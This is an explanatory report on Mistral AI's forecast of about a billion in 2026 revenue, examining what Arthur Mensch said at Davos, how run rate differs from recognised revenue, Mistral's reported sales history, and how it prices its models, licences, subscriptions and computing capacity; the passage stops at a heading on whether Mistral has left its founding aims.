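# Mistral AI's forecast of more than €1 billion in revenue for 2026

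## What Arthur Mensch said at Davos, and about which company

On 22 January 2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French artificial intelligence company Mistral AI, gave Bloomberg a television interview at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. When asked about revenue, he said, "We should cross a billion by the end of the year." He also expected to spend around a billion in 2026 on chips and related infrastructure. He said Mistral was looking at "a few opportunities" for acquisitions, but did not name a company, industry or country.

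Mistral builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sells access to them mainly to companies and governments. It was less than three years old when Mensch spoke. Journalists reported his remark as a forecast of more than €1 billion in revenue for 2026, which is a reasonable reading but more exact than what he said.

### The interview

The conversation lasted a little under ten minutes, and about five seconds of it concerned revenue. The first half was about geopolitics: whether European firms wanted to leave American suppliers, whether Mistral sold to armies, and whether China had fallen behind in AI. Bloomberg's write-up appears to have led with the question about China, judging by the extract in Slashdot's *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says* (2026).

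A transcript on Dailymotion includes the full exchange about revenue. The interviewer asks, "Do you have a revenue goal for this year?" Mensch says that they do and gives the figure of a billion. The interviewer says "Okay" and moves on without asking which currency he means, how Mistral counts its revenue, or whether "by the end of the year" refers to total revenue for 2026 or the level of sales reached by December.

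The next question was about capital expenditure, or "capex", the money a company spends on things it will use for years. For Mistral, these are mostly chips, servers and data centre equipment. Mensch put capex at "around a billion" for the year and tied it to Mistral Compute, the company's own computing business. He said Mistral had started in 2025 to build clusters (large groups of linked servers) and install them in rented data centres. He reasoned that a company with its own models, software and processors can sell a complete cloud service and compete with the few providers that already offer one.

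The interviewer then misspoke and repeated the spending figure as "one trillion euros". Mensch corrected the number, joking that a trillion would be hard for the GDP of France, but did not correct the currency. Nobody mentioned euros at any other point in the discussion of the spending or revenue figures. Mensch therefore tacitly accepted euros for the spending but named no currency for the revenue.

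Mensch still most likely meant euros. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), he told the deputies that Mistral was worth 12 billion euros and was aiming for 1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. The second figure again lacks a currency, but it comes right after a sum in euros, and he was speaking to the French parliament. His wording was weaker than at Davos in January, when he said Mistral "should cross" a billion.

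The transcript has slightly more about acquisitions than the news reports did. Mensch would not say that Mistral was on the hunt, but he said it was "in the process of doing a few and looking at a few opportunities". The French news agency AFP quoted a shorter version that mentioned only looking at opportunities. If the transcript is right, some purchases were already under way in January. The transcript seems to be machine-made and gets some words wrong ("data sensors" for data centres, "advanced ships" for advanced chips), but transcription errors of this kind don't usually add a whole phrase.

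Two of Mensch's other answers bear on the forecast. Asked whether too much money was going into AI, he replied that companies take years to change how they work, and that Mistral had chosen to be "a little more conservative than some". He argued that spending billions on training new models is risky when other developers keep giving away better ones. Asked about listing Mistral's shares, he said that the company had raised money the previous September and that a listing was "very, very far away". A year earlier, also on Bloomberg at Davos, he had answered the same question with "Of course that's the plan", as Fortune (2025) reported. The two answers are compatible, but the later one gives investors much less reason to expect a listing soon.

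### What the news reports added

AFP supplied most of what readers now associate with the forecast. Its article, which Citizen Digital published in Kenya as *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026), gave the figure in euros and described it as revenue "this year", both of which are AFP's interpretation. The article also quoted Mensch's sentence in full and noted that he was answering a question about revenue, so a careful reader could tell his words from AFP's interpretation.

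Other outlets reported the forecast less precisely. Maddyness, a French news site for start-ups, printed the quotation as "one billion in revenue", moving a word from the interviewer's question into Mensch's answer. Le Monde ran the AFP text under a summary that called the billion "earnings". Climateer Investing's blog post *French AI firm Mistral predicts revenue of €1 billion in 2026* (2026) reproduces the summary. "Earnings" usually means profit, and Mensch did not forecast a profit for 2026. He said only that Mistral could see profitability "down the road".

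Le Monde also converted the €1 billion to $1.2 billion. At that rate, $1 billion is about €830 million, so where the currency is missing, the amount differs by about €170 million depending on whether the figure is in euros or dollars.

AFP's article also explains why the forecast drew attention. Europe has few large AI developers, and a billion euros in revenue would put Mistral in the lead among them. Mistral would still be far behind OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than seven times what Mistral hoped to reach a year later. Investors had valued the companies accordingly, with Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025 and the largest American developers in the hundreds of billions. The timing added to the interest, since President Trump's demand for Greenland had made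 European dependence on American technology a main topic of the week.

### The company

Mensch founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix on 28 April 2023. Lample is now its chief science officer and Lacroix its chief technology officer. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch calls himself "a scientist by training", with a doctorate that combined machine learning and brain imaging. He then joined Google DeepMind, where he contributed to Chinchilla, according to the investment analysts at Contrary Research. That project studied how to balance the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from. Lample and Lacroix spent years in Meta's AI division and worked together on the February 2023 paper that introduced Meta's Llama models.

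According to Contrary Research, Mistral's three founders had been discussing since 2021 how to turn the industry back towards openness. Mensch gave the deputies a more commercial explanation in May 2026. He said their time at the big American companies had convinced them that a handful of firms would control the market, and that they set up Mistral to prevent this. They began with about fifteen people in France and England, nearly all researchers.

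Their method was to give models away. A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, so customers can use those models only through the companies' own services or their partners'. Publishing the weights lets anyone download a model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Mistral did this in September 2023 with its first model, Mistral 7B, which has about seven billion parameters. Mensch calls such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because developers who release the weights often withhold the training data.

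Mistral has kept some of its later models closed, but in July *What is Mistral AI?* (Staley, 2026) described the open ones as what the company is primarily known for. Mensch told the deputies frankly that the purpose of open models is to help a newcomer dislodge established companies.

A free download brings in no money by itself. Mistral earns revenue by running models for customers who do not want to run them themselves, licensing software to those who do, and sending engineers to build applications for particular businesses. TIME (2026) counted more than 100 large corporate customers in April 2026, along with several European governments. Maddyness also lists consumer subscriptions to Le Chat, the company's chatbot (since renamed Vibe), as a source of revenue, though Mensch told the deputies that the consumer business was not significant. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's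 hands* also emphasizes organizations over consumers, advertising "Mission-critical AI for enterprises and governments".

Mistral hired its first employee in June 2023 and its hundredth in September 2024, and by May 2026 it had about a thousand.

### The terms

Part of Mistral's income depends on how much customers use its models, which the industry measures in tokens. A token is a small piece of whatever a model reads or produces. Mensch's examples for the deputies were a few letters of a word, a digit, a few pixels of an image or a very short sound. Suppliers charge per million tokens. Inference is the process by which a trained model produces tokens in response to a customer's request. Training costs a lot before a model earns anything, whereas the cost of inference rises with every request. Both need the same kind of chips, so a company that expects to sell more tokens also expects to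 buy more hardware.

Accountants deduct wages in the year they are earned, but spread capital expenditure, such as the cost of a server, over the years in which the company uses the equipment. If Mistral takes in €1 billion in 2026 and spends the same amount on equipment, only part of that spending will be deducted from revenue in that year's accounts, though Mistral will still need the cash to pay for it.

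AI companies use the word "revenue" for at least three different measures. Recognised revenue, the figure in a company's accounts, is the value of the services it delivered in a period, here the calendar year 2026. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of the subscriptions and continuing contracts in force on a given day. The annualised run rate scales recent sales up to a full year, usually by multiplying the latest month's sales by twelve, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains.

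If a bank signs a contract worth €12 million a year and the service starts on 1 December, the supplier recognises €1 million of revenue by New Year, and its ARR and run rate both rise by €12 million. If the bank instead pays €1 million for a one-off consulting project in December, the supplier recognises the same revenue, but its ARR doesn't change because the fee isn't recurring. Its run rate still rises by €12 million, even though the supplier may never receive a second payment.

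No accounting standard sets out how to calculate a run rate, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns that companies define it differently. Some annualise recent revenue, and others annualise recent bookings. Anthropic reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and adds its monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12 (Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison 2026). The press often ignores these distinctions. Sharecast News (2026) reported in February that Mistral's "revenues" had grown twentyfold in a year, but the claim was based on two run rates, $20 million and "north of $400m". Maddyness set the €1 billion figure from Davos beside €300 million of ARR from the previous September without distinguishing revenue from ARR.

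For a company growing this fast, run rate and recognised revenue can differ widely. A run rate of $400 million is about €28 million a month at Le Monde's exchange rate. If Mistral started 2026 at that level and its monthly sales rose in equal steps to €83 million in December, its run rate would reach €1 billion that month, but its recognised revenue for the year would be only about €670 million. To recognise €1 billion in 2026, again with equal monthly increases, it would need to sell about €139 million in December, a run rate of nearly €1.7 billion.

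## What the billion measures and how close Mistral has come

Mistral's billion most likely describes the annualized pace of sales the company hopes to reach in December 2026, roughly $80 million a month, rather than its total sales for the year. In February, Mensch gave a run rate "north of $400 million", and Mistral does not appear to have published a newer figure. That was about 40% of $1 billion, or a third of €1 billion. Growth in the months just before February looks much too slow to meet the target, though this may partly reflect how Mistral reported its numbers.

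### The target in its different versions

AFP reported from Davos a target of €1 billion in revenue for 2026. The Financial Times published an interview with Mensch on 11 February, and The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* gives that newspaper's figure as $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, which differs from AFP's in both currency and measure.

PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* describes the $400 million in the same interview as a run rate based on the prior month's sales, presumably January's, which would have been a little over $33 million. Because a run rate includes one-off fees, it could be well above Mistral's recurring revenue. An April Forbes profile, reproduced in QOSHE's *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026), attributes "a chunk" of the company's revenue to consulting deals. If a quarter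 of January's sales had come from one-off projects, recurring revenue would have been about $300 million and would have to grow 3.3-fold to reach a billion, compared with 2.5-fold for the run rate. However, "annual recurring revenue" may just be another name for the run rate here.

Mensch gave the most exact version of the target to Forbes, saying Mistral was on track to start making around $80 million a month by December. A billion dollars a year is $83 million a month, so this is the same target, rounded. His statement is also the best evidence that "by the end of the year" meant reaching that monthly rate by December, since "start" implies that Mistral would make less than that earlier in the year.

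Mensch's sworn testimony to the French parliament in May fits this reading, though less clearly. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said "nous visons 1 milliard de revenus d'ici à la fin de l'année". Like "by" in English, "d'ici à" suits a level that the company reaches at some date, but it can also describe a total that builds up until then. His choice of "revenus" is slight evidence too. The term for a company's sales in French accounts is "chiffre d'affaires", which Mensch used moments later when he told the deputies what share of sales came from France. He may have said "revenus" only because he usually discusses the target in English.

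Two later articles return to the ordinary word "revenue". In *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, published in Fortune in August, Nolan (2026) wrote that Mistral had been on track, "as of early 2026", to pass $1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026), published on 8 September, says that Mistral is aiming for one billion euros in revenue "sur l'exercice 2026" (over the 2026 financial year). This is the clearest statement of the opposite reading, since on its face it means recognised revenue, in euros, for twelve months.

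The Journal du Net sentence deserves some weight because the article followed a conversation between Mensch and the radio station France Inter about Mistral's new funding. But the article does not attribute the target to him, and the wording could easily have come from the January coverage. Mensch's statements are either ambiguous (Davos, the parliament) or plainly about a monthly rate (Forbes). The arithmetic is also strong evidence against a full-year total of €1 billion.

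### What each version would require

Suppose Mistral's sales grow by the same percentage every month. Call the run rate at the start of the year R₀ and the run rate at the end R₁. The revenue that the company recognises over the year equals the average run rate during it, and for steady percentage growth that average is

(R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁ / R₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a start at $400 million and an end at $1 billion, the top of the fraction is $600 million and the bottom is ln(2.5), or 0.916. The result is about $655 million. This is less than the midpoint of $700 million because a fixed percentage adds more dollars each month as sales get bigger, so much of the increase comes late in the year.

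The table applies the formula to four versions of the target. Each calculation starts from a run rate of $400 million at New Year and uses Le Monde's January exchange rate of $1.20 to the euro.

| Version of the target | Run rate needed at the end of 2026 | Growth over the year | Revenue recognised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate of $1 billion | $1 billion | 2.5-fold | $655 million (€546 million) |
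| Run rate of €1 billion | $1.2 billion | 3-fold | $728 million (€607 million) |
| Recognised revenue of $1 billion | about $2 billion | 5-fold | $1 billion (€833 million) |
| Recognised revenue of €1 billion | about $2.7 billion | 6.7-fold | $1.2 billion (€1 billion) |

If sales grew by the same amount each month instead of the same percentage, the year-end run rate needed in the last row would fall from $2.7 billion to about $2 billion. Actual sales won't follow either pattern exactly. A few large contracts early in the year would raise the total, but even many contracts signed in November would barely affect it.

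If December is Mistral's best month of 2026, the year's revenue cannot exceed twelve times December's. With December at $80 million, the maximum is $960 million, or €800 million. January brought in only about $33 million, so even if monthly revenue had jumped to $80 million on 1 February and stayed there, Mistral would have recognised about $913 million in 2026, or roughly €760 million. What Mensch told Forbes in April is therefore incompatible with €1 billion of revenue over the calendar year, unless Mistral also booked a very large one-off payment or sales later ran far ahead of his expectations.

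By September the full-year reading was even harder to defend. A company growing steadily from $33 million in January to $83 million in December would have recognised about $365 million by the end of August. To reach €1 billion for the year, it would then need around $195 million a month for four months, up from about $60 million in August. If Journal du Net had the target right, either Mistral's sales were already far above Mensch's April path or the company was going to miss by a wide margin.

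The choice of currency matters less. Nolan's article converts €330 million to $377 million, or about $1.14 to the euro, which makes €1 billion worth $1.14 billion, down from $1.2 billion in January. A stronger dollar makes a dollar target harder to reach for a company that sells mainly in euros, and Mensch told the deputies that about 75% of Mistral's sales were in Europe. To show a run rate of $1 billion, Mistral would need December sales of about €69 million at the January rate of $1.20, or €73 million at the August rate of $1.14. That difference is 5%, while the easiest and hardest versions in the table differ by a factor of 2.7.

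### The revenue figures so far

Mistral's few public revenue figures use at least three different measures. The Forbes profile on QOSHE gives only an upper limit for 2024, when revenue was reportedly "well short of $50 million". Mensch's comparison in the Financial Times puts the annual run rate in early 2025 at $20 million. These figures are compatible, because if sales rose through 2024 to an annual pace of $20 million by January 2025, total revenue for 2024 would have been below $20 million.

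In 2025, the Financial Times estimated that Mistral's annual sales had probably passed $100 million, according to The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*. In the same report, Mensch said revenue had tripled since early 2025, and the newspaper wrote that Mistral had recently signed contracts worth several hundred million dollars. The company was then considering a funding round of up to $1 billion, so the report presumably predates the much larger round of September 2025.

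Maddyness gives Mistral's ARR for September 2025 as €300 million, about $360 million. Forbes gives revenue for the whole of 2025 as $200 million. The Forbes figure is the only specific amount in the series for a completed year, so it is the closest to recognised revenue, although Forbes does not say how it was calculated.

Other publications date the February run rate differently. TIME says annualised revenue reached $400 million in early 2026, while Nolan says it exceeded that amount in 2025. Both can be true if Mistral passed $400 million around December and Mensch first mentioned it in February.

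| Period | Figure | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | well under $50 million | revenue for the year | Forbes, reproduced by QOSHE |
| Early 2025 | $20 million | run rate | Mensch to the Financial Times, in PYMNTS |
| 2025, probably before September | probably over $100 million | annual sales | Financial Times estimate, in The Decoder |
| September 2025 | €300 million (about $360 million) | ARR | Maddyness |
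| 2025 | $200 million | revenue for the year | Forbes, reproduced by QOSHE |
| January 2026 | over $400 million | run rate | Mensch to the Financial Times, in PYMNTS |
| December 2026 (target) | around $80 million a month | monthly sales | Mensch to Forbes, reproduced by QOSHE |

### Do the figures agree with one another?

They agree better than one might expect from such a mixture, with one awkward stretch in the winter of 2025–26.

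The tripling that Mensch described during 2025 would fit the $20 million January figure if he was counting from slightly later in the year. Tripling to $100 million implies a start of about $33 million, whereas growth from $20 million would be fivefold. Sales grew about 44% a month between January and September 2025, from $20 million to $360 million. At that pace $20 million becomes $33 million in around six weeks, and someone speaking loosely of "early 2025" could easily mean March.

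Forbes's figure of $200 million for 2025 is a better test because a full-year total depends on every month. If the run rate had climbed smoothly from $20 million to $400 million over the year, the formula would give revenue of only about $127 million. Forbes's figure is more than 50% higher, so sales must have risen earlier in the year than smooth growth would imply, as the September figure suggests. Applying the formula separately to the rise from $20 million in January to $360 million in September, and then to $400 million in January 2026, gives a total of about $205 million.

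That match is surprisingly close. The three figures come from different publications and involve two currencies and at least two measures, so some of the agreement could be luck. Still, it makes any one of them harder to dismiss as a mistake or an exaggeration, and it means the slowdown is probably real to some degree. Going from $360 million to $400 million is growth of about 11% in four months, or five counting to the February interview. That is between 2% and 3% a month, down from more than 40% a month in the spring and summer.

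Mistral needed to grow nearly 9% a month to get from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December. At the winter's pace, it would end 2026 at between $500 million and $535 million.

### How seriously to take the slow winter

In September, Mistral might have counted contracts that had not yet started to bring in sales. The "several hundred million dollars" of contracts that the Financial Times reported are obvious candidates, and Nolan quotes Mistral's chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, as saying that most customers are on "very large strategic" multiyear deals. Counting such a deal in full at signing would inflate ARR in the autumn and make the following months look flat while Mistral delivered the work.

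Mistral's 2025 revenue suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If the true run rate in September had been $200 million, with the rest signed but not yet running, revenue for the year would have been about $150 million, but Forbes reports $200 million. One-off fees could explain some of the difference, and Forbes's figure is obviously round, but $50 million is a large gap for a company of this size.

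"North of $400 million" may also have been an understatement, since companies like to announce round thresholds and a chief executive can keep quoting one for months after passing it. If the January run rate was $450 million, it had grown by nearly 6% a month since September, and the growth needed to reach a billion by December would drop to about 7.5% a month. If it was $500 million, it had grown by 8.6% a month, already faster than the 6.5% needed from then on. Either figure would be consistent with the $200 million for 2025, since most of the extra sales would fall in the last weeks of the year or in January. It seems a little odd, though, for Mensch to tell a newspaper "north of $400 million" if he could have said half a billion, so the phrase most naturally means something in the low or middle 400s.

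Sales to large organisations also tend to be uneven. Forbes describes Mistral's deals as slow to negotiate but sizeable. When ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, led Mistral's September 2025 funding round, the two companies also signed an agreement, and ASML planned to use Mistral's AI in its own products and research. A few agreements of that size in one quarter and none in the next would make revenue jump and then level off, even if demand stayed the same. If that happened, the four months of slow growth would be a poor guide to growth in the eleven months that followed.

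Definitions, rounding and timing could each explain part of the plateau, but the public figures do not show how much each contributed. To reach the $1 billion target, Mistral still had to grow faster than its most recent publicly measurable rate, unless January's run rate was close to half a billion. It did not have to match its growth of early 2025. A 2.5-fold increase in a year would be modest compared with the twentyfold rise that Mensch reported for the year before, which was mostly due to a very small starting base.

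### Where the target stood in the autumn

Mistral does not appear to have publicly withdrawn or changed its forecast of more than €1 billion, or to have said how much of that revenue it had earned. Nolan's August article, which drew on conversations with Mensch, both of his co-founders and the chief revenue officer, still used the $400 million run rate and an expectation from early 2026.

A month later, Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced €3 billion in new funding at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The announcement says that Mistral operates in 20 countries and serves more than 125 large companies, but it gives no revenue, run rate or sales target. On a steady path to $1 billion, the run rate from August's sales would have been about $717 million, which a company might well want to publish during a record fundraising. It might also prefer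 to keep that figure from competitors and from customers who are negotiating prices. As a private company with no listing planned for 2026, Mistral also had less reason than a listed one to report its sales. The omission is mildly discouraging, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that Mistral was falling short.

In February the Financial Times reported that Mistral had more than 100 large corporate customers. The September figure of more than 125 suggests an increase of roughly a quarter, though both numbers are minimums. If those customers supplied all the revenue, they would average $4 million each at a $400 million run rate with 100 customers, and $8 million each at $1 billion with 125. Most of the growth would therefore have to come from existing customers spending more or new ones signing much bigger contracts. That is possible for a supplier whose customers begin with one department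 and expand, but the customer count alone isn't enough to tell whether it happened.

Mistral's higher valuation is also some evidence that its sales kept rising, since investors in a round of this size normally see a company's sales figures before they commit. In September 2025 they valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, or 39 times its reported ARR of €300 million. At the same multiple, the September 2026 valuation of €21.3 billion implies a run rate of about €545 million, or some $620 million at the August exchange rate. If sales had stayed near $400 million, investors would have paid around 61 times the run rate. The valuation is weak evidence of how much sales rose, because investors also pay for future growth, data centres and a European supplier's political value, and the multiple they accept one year doesn't predict what they will accept the next.

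Mistral also released a new flagship model, Large 4, on 6 October. Two days later Mensch told France Inter that the company was only a few months from catching up with the American leaders, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). A better model could quickly lift sales to customers who pay by use. Any increase by December would count in full towards a run rate target, but would add little to the year's recognised revenue because less than three months remained. Large organisations that took months to negotiate their earlier contracts are unlikely to have signed and started many new ones by Christmas, so most of the revenue Large 4 brings in from them will probably fall in 2027.

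## What Mistral sells and how it charges

How quickly a new model brings in revenue depends on how customers pay for it. Mistral sells hosted models, software licences, engineering services, subscriptions to its assistant, custom model training and, increasingly, computing capacity.

Mistral does not appear to have published a breakdown of revenue by product. When a deputy asked in May what share of sales came from the public sector, Mensch gave an estimate only for "la partie logiciels", the software side, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. Contracts with large organisations seem to bring in most of the revenue. According to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), most customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud environments. Mensch has said that consumers contribute little revenue.

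### Hosted models

Developers usually access a hosted model through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. Mistral charges per million tokens, and the tokens the model generates (output) cost more than those the customer sends (input). Mensch gave the deputies an example of €1 for input and €3 for output, without naming the model. Mistral's documentation lists its current flagship, Large 4, at $0.70 for input and $2.10 for output.

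Suppose an insurer uses Large 4 to draft replies to a million customer emails a month. Each request contains 3,000 tokens of instructions and policy rules that never change, plus 2,000 tokens for the email and the customer's file. Each reply takes 600 tokens. Over the month, the insurer pays $3,500 for 5 billion input tokens at $0.70 per million and $1,260 for 600 million output tokens at $2.10 per million, or $4,760 in total.

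It can pay less by letting Mistral store, or "cache", the part that repeats. Cached input costs $0.07 per million tokens, so the 3 billion repeated tokens cost $210 instead of $2,100, and the bill drops to $2,870.

The table shows the same workload on other models. All prices except Large 4's and Mensch's come from the API list in Mistral's *Pricing*. Mistral also hosts GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

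| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Insurer's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Small 4 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $1,110 |
| Large 4, with caching | $0.70 ($0.07 cached) / $2.10 | $2,870 |
| Large 4, no caching | $0.70 / $2.10 | $4,760 |
| Mensch's example | €1 / €3 | €6,800 |
| GLM 5.3, no caching | $1.40 / $4.40 | $9,640 |
| Medium 3.5 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $12,000 |

Despite its name, Medium costs much more than Large. One likely reason is that Large 4 uses only about 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which makes it cheaper to run.

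Discounts and surcharges can change the bill substantially. Mistral's *Pricing* page for its subscription plans offers half price for batch processing of high-volume work. An older English version of the API list, also part of Mistral's *Pricing*, adds 75% on some models for customers who want higher usage limits, premium support and control over where Mistral processes their data. If that surcharge applied to Large 4, the insurer's $2,870 bill would rise to about $5,020.

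The biggest unknown is how many tokens the model generates. Large 4 can reason before it answers, and Mistral sets the highest of three effort levels by default. If the model generated 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each email, and Mistral billed them as output, as AI companies usually do, the bill with caching would rise from $2,870 to $9,170.

Even so, these are small sums for Mistral. With caching, the insurer would pay about $34,000 a year to answer emails, less than a hundredth of the roughly $4 million that the average large customer may have been spending at January's rate.

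Mensch told the deputies that software development was the leading use of AI. He estimated that an employee could use on the order of €30 of tokens per day, or roughly €10,000 a year. At that rate, 400 programmers would cost their employer €4 million a year. He did not say that Mistral's customers were already paying this much.

Some of Mistral's newer models cost more per token than their predecessors. When Medium 3 came out in May 2025, Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, gave its price as $0.40 for input and $2 for output. Medium 3.5 costs 3.75 times as much for both. Large 4 costs 40% more than Large 3. During Large 4's public preview in October, Mistral showed crossed-out prices of $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output and offered the model at half that, which is almost exactly the current price. Mistral may have decided that customers would not pay the full price, or it may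 never have expected them to.

Pay-as-you-go customers can leave at any time, and switching to another supplier's API often takes only days, at least for simple uses. Pay-as-you-go revenue is therefore probably Mistral's least secure income from businesses. It can also grow the fastest, because bills rise in proportion to usage without any negotiation.

### Licences and the engineers who come with them

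A bank or an army that won't send its data to an outside supplier can run Mistral's models and software itself. The customer buys the chips, servers and storage, and Mistral charges under what Mensch called "a licence-type model", with services on top. Mistral does not publish prices for these deals and asks enterprise customers on its plans page to get in touch.

This income should be much steadier than token sales. Mensch told the deputies that plenty of private companies commit to Mistral for five or seven years. A licence fee also doesn't have to depend on usage, so Mistral may earn little extra in the short run when these customers use its models more.

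Services include adapting a model to the customer's work and building applications with the customer's staff. Mensch argued that European companies are more open to such partnerships, that American suppliers can't easily copy the approach, and that the resulting revenue is therefore easier to defend. This is plausible because a company that has built a claims system around one supplier's software will hesitate to rebuild it. But the fee for building the system ends when the project does, so Mistral then needs a licence, a support contract or another project to keep earning revenue. Unlike token sales, each new project also takes more of its engineers' time.

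Some customers buy Mistral's models through a cloud company instead. Under Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms*, the cloud company bills these customers and collects the fees. Mistral may record the full price as revenue or only its share, depending on the contract and the accounting treatment.

### Subscriptions to Vibe

Vibe, formerly Le Chat, has a free version and several paid ones. Before tax, Pro costs $14.99 a month, or $5.99 for verified students, and Team costs $24.99 per user per month. Enterprise, which includes custom models and private deployment, has no public price.

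According to Mistral's *Subscription* help page, each plan includes a monthly allowance that the customer can use for coding with Vibe, on the API or in Studio, Mistral's platform for building and running AI agents. Customers who use up the allowance can switch on pay-as-you-go and pay by the token. Mistral can therefore earn both a fixed subscription fee and variable usage fees from the same customer.

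Individual subscriptions are unlikely to contribute much of the forecast revenue. A hundred thousand Pro subscribers would pay about $18 million a year, less than 2% of a billion dollars. Seats that companies buy for their employees could contribute more. At the Team price, 10,000 seats come to $3 million a year, though a company of that size would presumably negotiate a lower price.

### Custom models

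Forge is Mistral's product for training, aligning and evaluating models on a customer's own material. It suits organisations whose documents, machine data or code are very different from the public text that general models are trained on. Mistral does not publish a price for it.

For custom classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, Mistral charges a one-time training fee of $1 per million tokens. For as long as the customer keeps the model, it also charges $2 a month for storage and a price per token for use. Forge is a much larger product, but its contracts might divide in the same way, with a large payment for training followed by hosting or licence fees, though this is a guess based on the classifier prices.

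### Selling capacity, and hosting other companies' models

Mistral Compute, which the company's website also calls AI Cloud, rents out machines that customers can use to train or run models. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks lending for Mistral's data centre near Paris, describes the data centre as a site for training customers' models as well as Mistral's own.

Microsoft is the largest known buyer of Mistral's computing capacity. On 21 July Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's expanded European infrastructure for AI development and for its own cloud and AI services. They called the deal a "multibillion dollar commitment" from Microsoft and said Mistral would use thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Microsoft also began offering its customers Mistral's Medium 3.5 and a document-reading model. According to Euronext, Microsoft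 took no new stake in Mistral as part of the deal, and Mensch declined to give specifics. AFP reported in eNCA's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* that neither company would disclose the exact value or the amount of computing power.

The deal could be very large relative to Mistral's other business. "Multibillion" reasonably means at least $2 billion. If Microsoft had committed that much over five years, it would pay an average of $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's entire run rate in January. The announcement gives neither a start date nor a length, so it is unclear how much of this will fall in 2026. Mistral can recognise the revenue only as it supplies the capacity, and in July it was still adding the chips.

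Three weeks later Mistral began asking other companies for similar promises. Under its "European Compute Units" scheme, a group of enterprises commits to buying capacity over several years. Mistral uses their combined demand to decide what to build and where, and the participants get access to what it builds. They can spend their units on any product in Mistral Compute. At the same time, Mistral introduced a Priority Tier, which guarantees a level of service to customers who can't tolerate delays or outages.

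In the same August announcement, Mistral opened its platform to other developers' open models. Until then it had run only its own, according to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*. The first was Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which Mistral replaced with GLM 5.3 within two months. GLM 5.3 costs at least twice as much per token as Mistral's flagship, Large 4, so a customer who chooses it may bring in more revenue than one who stays with Large 4. Whether it also brings in more profit depends on what each model costs to run.

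Mistral is not the only model developer to sell capacity. Business Report (2026) cites a May deal between Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Anthropic, made when advanced chips were scarce.

### Which sales are recurring

Under the strict definition of ARR, Mistral's products would divide like this:

| Product | How Mistral charges | Recurring? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | By token, page, minute of audio or call | No, except for any minimum the customer has committed to |
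| Software licences | Negotiated fee, often under a long contract | Yes, if the fee continues |
| Services | Negotiated, usually by project | No, except for continuing support |
| Vibe | Per user per month | Yes, except for usage beyond the allowance |
| Forge | Negotiated | Training no; later hosting or licence fees yes |
| Computing capacity | Commitments over several years | Yes, once the service has started |

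Companies often extend the term "recurring revenue" to token sales, arguing that most customers come back each month. Mistral has not published its own definition.

### Charging for models that anyone can download

Customers pay Mistral partly because of the hardware needed to run its models. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, mentions a compressed version for Nvidia's recent chips. At roughly half a byte per parameter, even that version would take up more than 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. An insurer that can rent the model for $2,870 a month has little reason to buy and staff its own servers. Large organisations more often have the machines, and they pay for support and for software to manage the models.

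The licence also determines who has to pay. Mistral uses several:

- Small 4 and Large 3 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use them commercially for free.
- Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the coding model Devstral 2, gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Medium 3.5 also has a "Modified MIT" licence, though its terms may differ.
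- Large 4 has a new "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight" licence. By Cornelißen's account, the model is free to use until a company starts selling hosting of it.
- The speech generator Voxtral TTS is free only for non-commercial use.
- Mistral sells Codestral, another coding model, under its commercial "Premier" label.

The Devstral 2 limit doesn't affect start-ups, but big companies have to negotiate. Mistral itself would exceed the limit, with about $33 million of sales in January. Large 4's licence, by contrast, lets a multinational run the flagship on its own servers without paying for the model, but prevents cloud companies from undercutting Mistral by hosting it. This protects token sales but gives up some bargaining power over licence fees, an odd choice if most customers run the models themselves. Mistral may be counting on those customers to pay for related products and services.

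On its plans page, Mistral answers a question about self-hosting by saying that its open-weight models are under Apache 2.0 for research and individual use, and that commercial deployments need a Mistral licence. This is muddled, because Apache 2.0 does not restrict commercial use.

### Has Mistral left its original promise behind?

Critics can argue that Mistral has drifted from both of its founding aims, which were to offer open models and to keep a few American companies from controlling the market.

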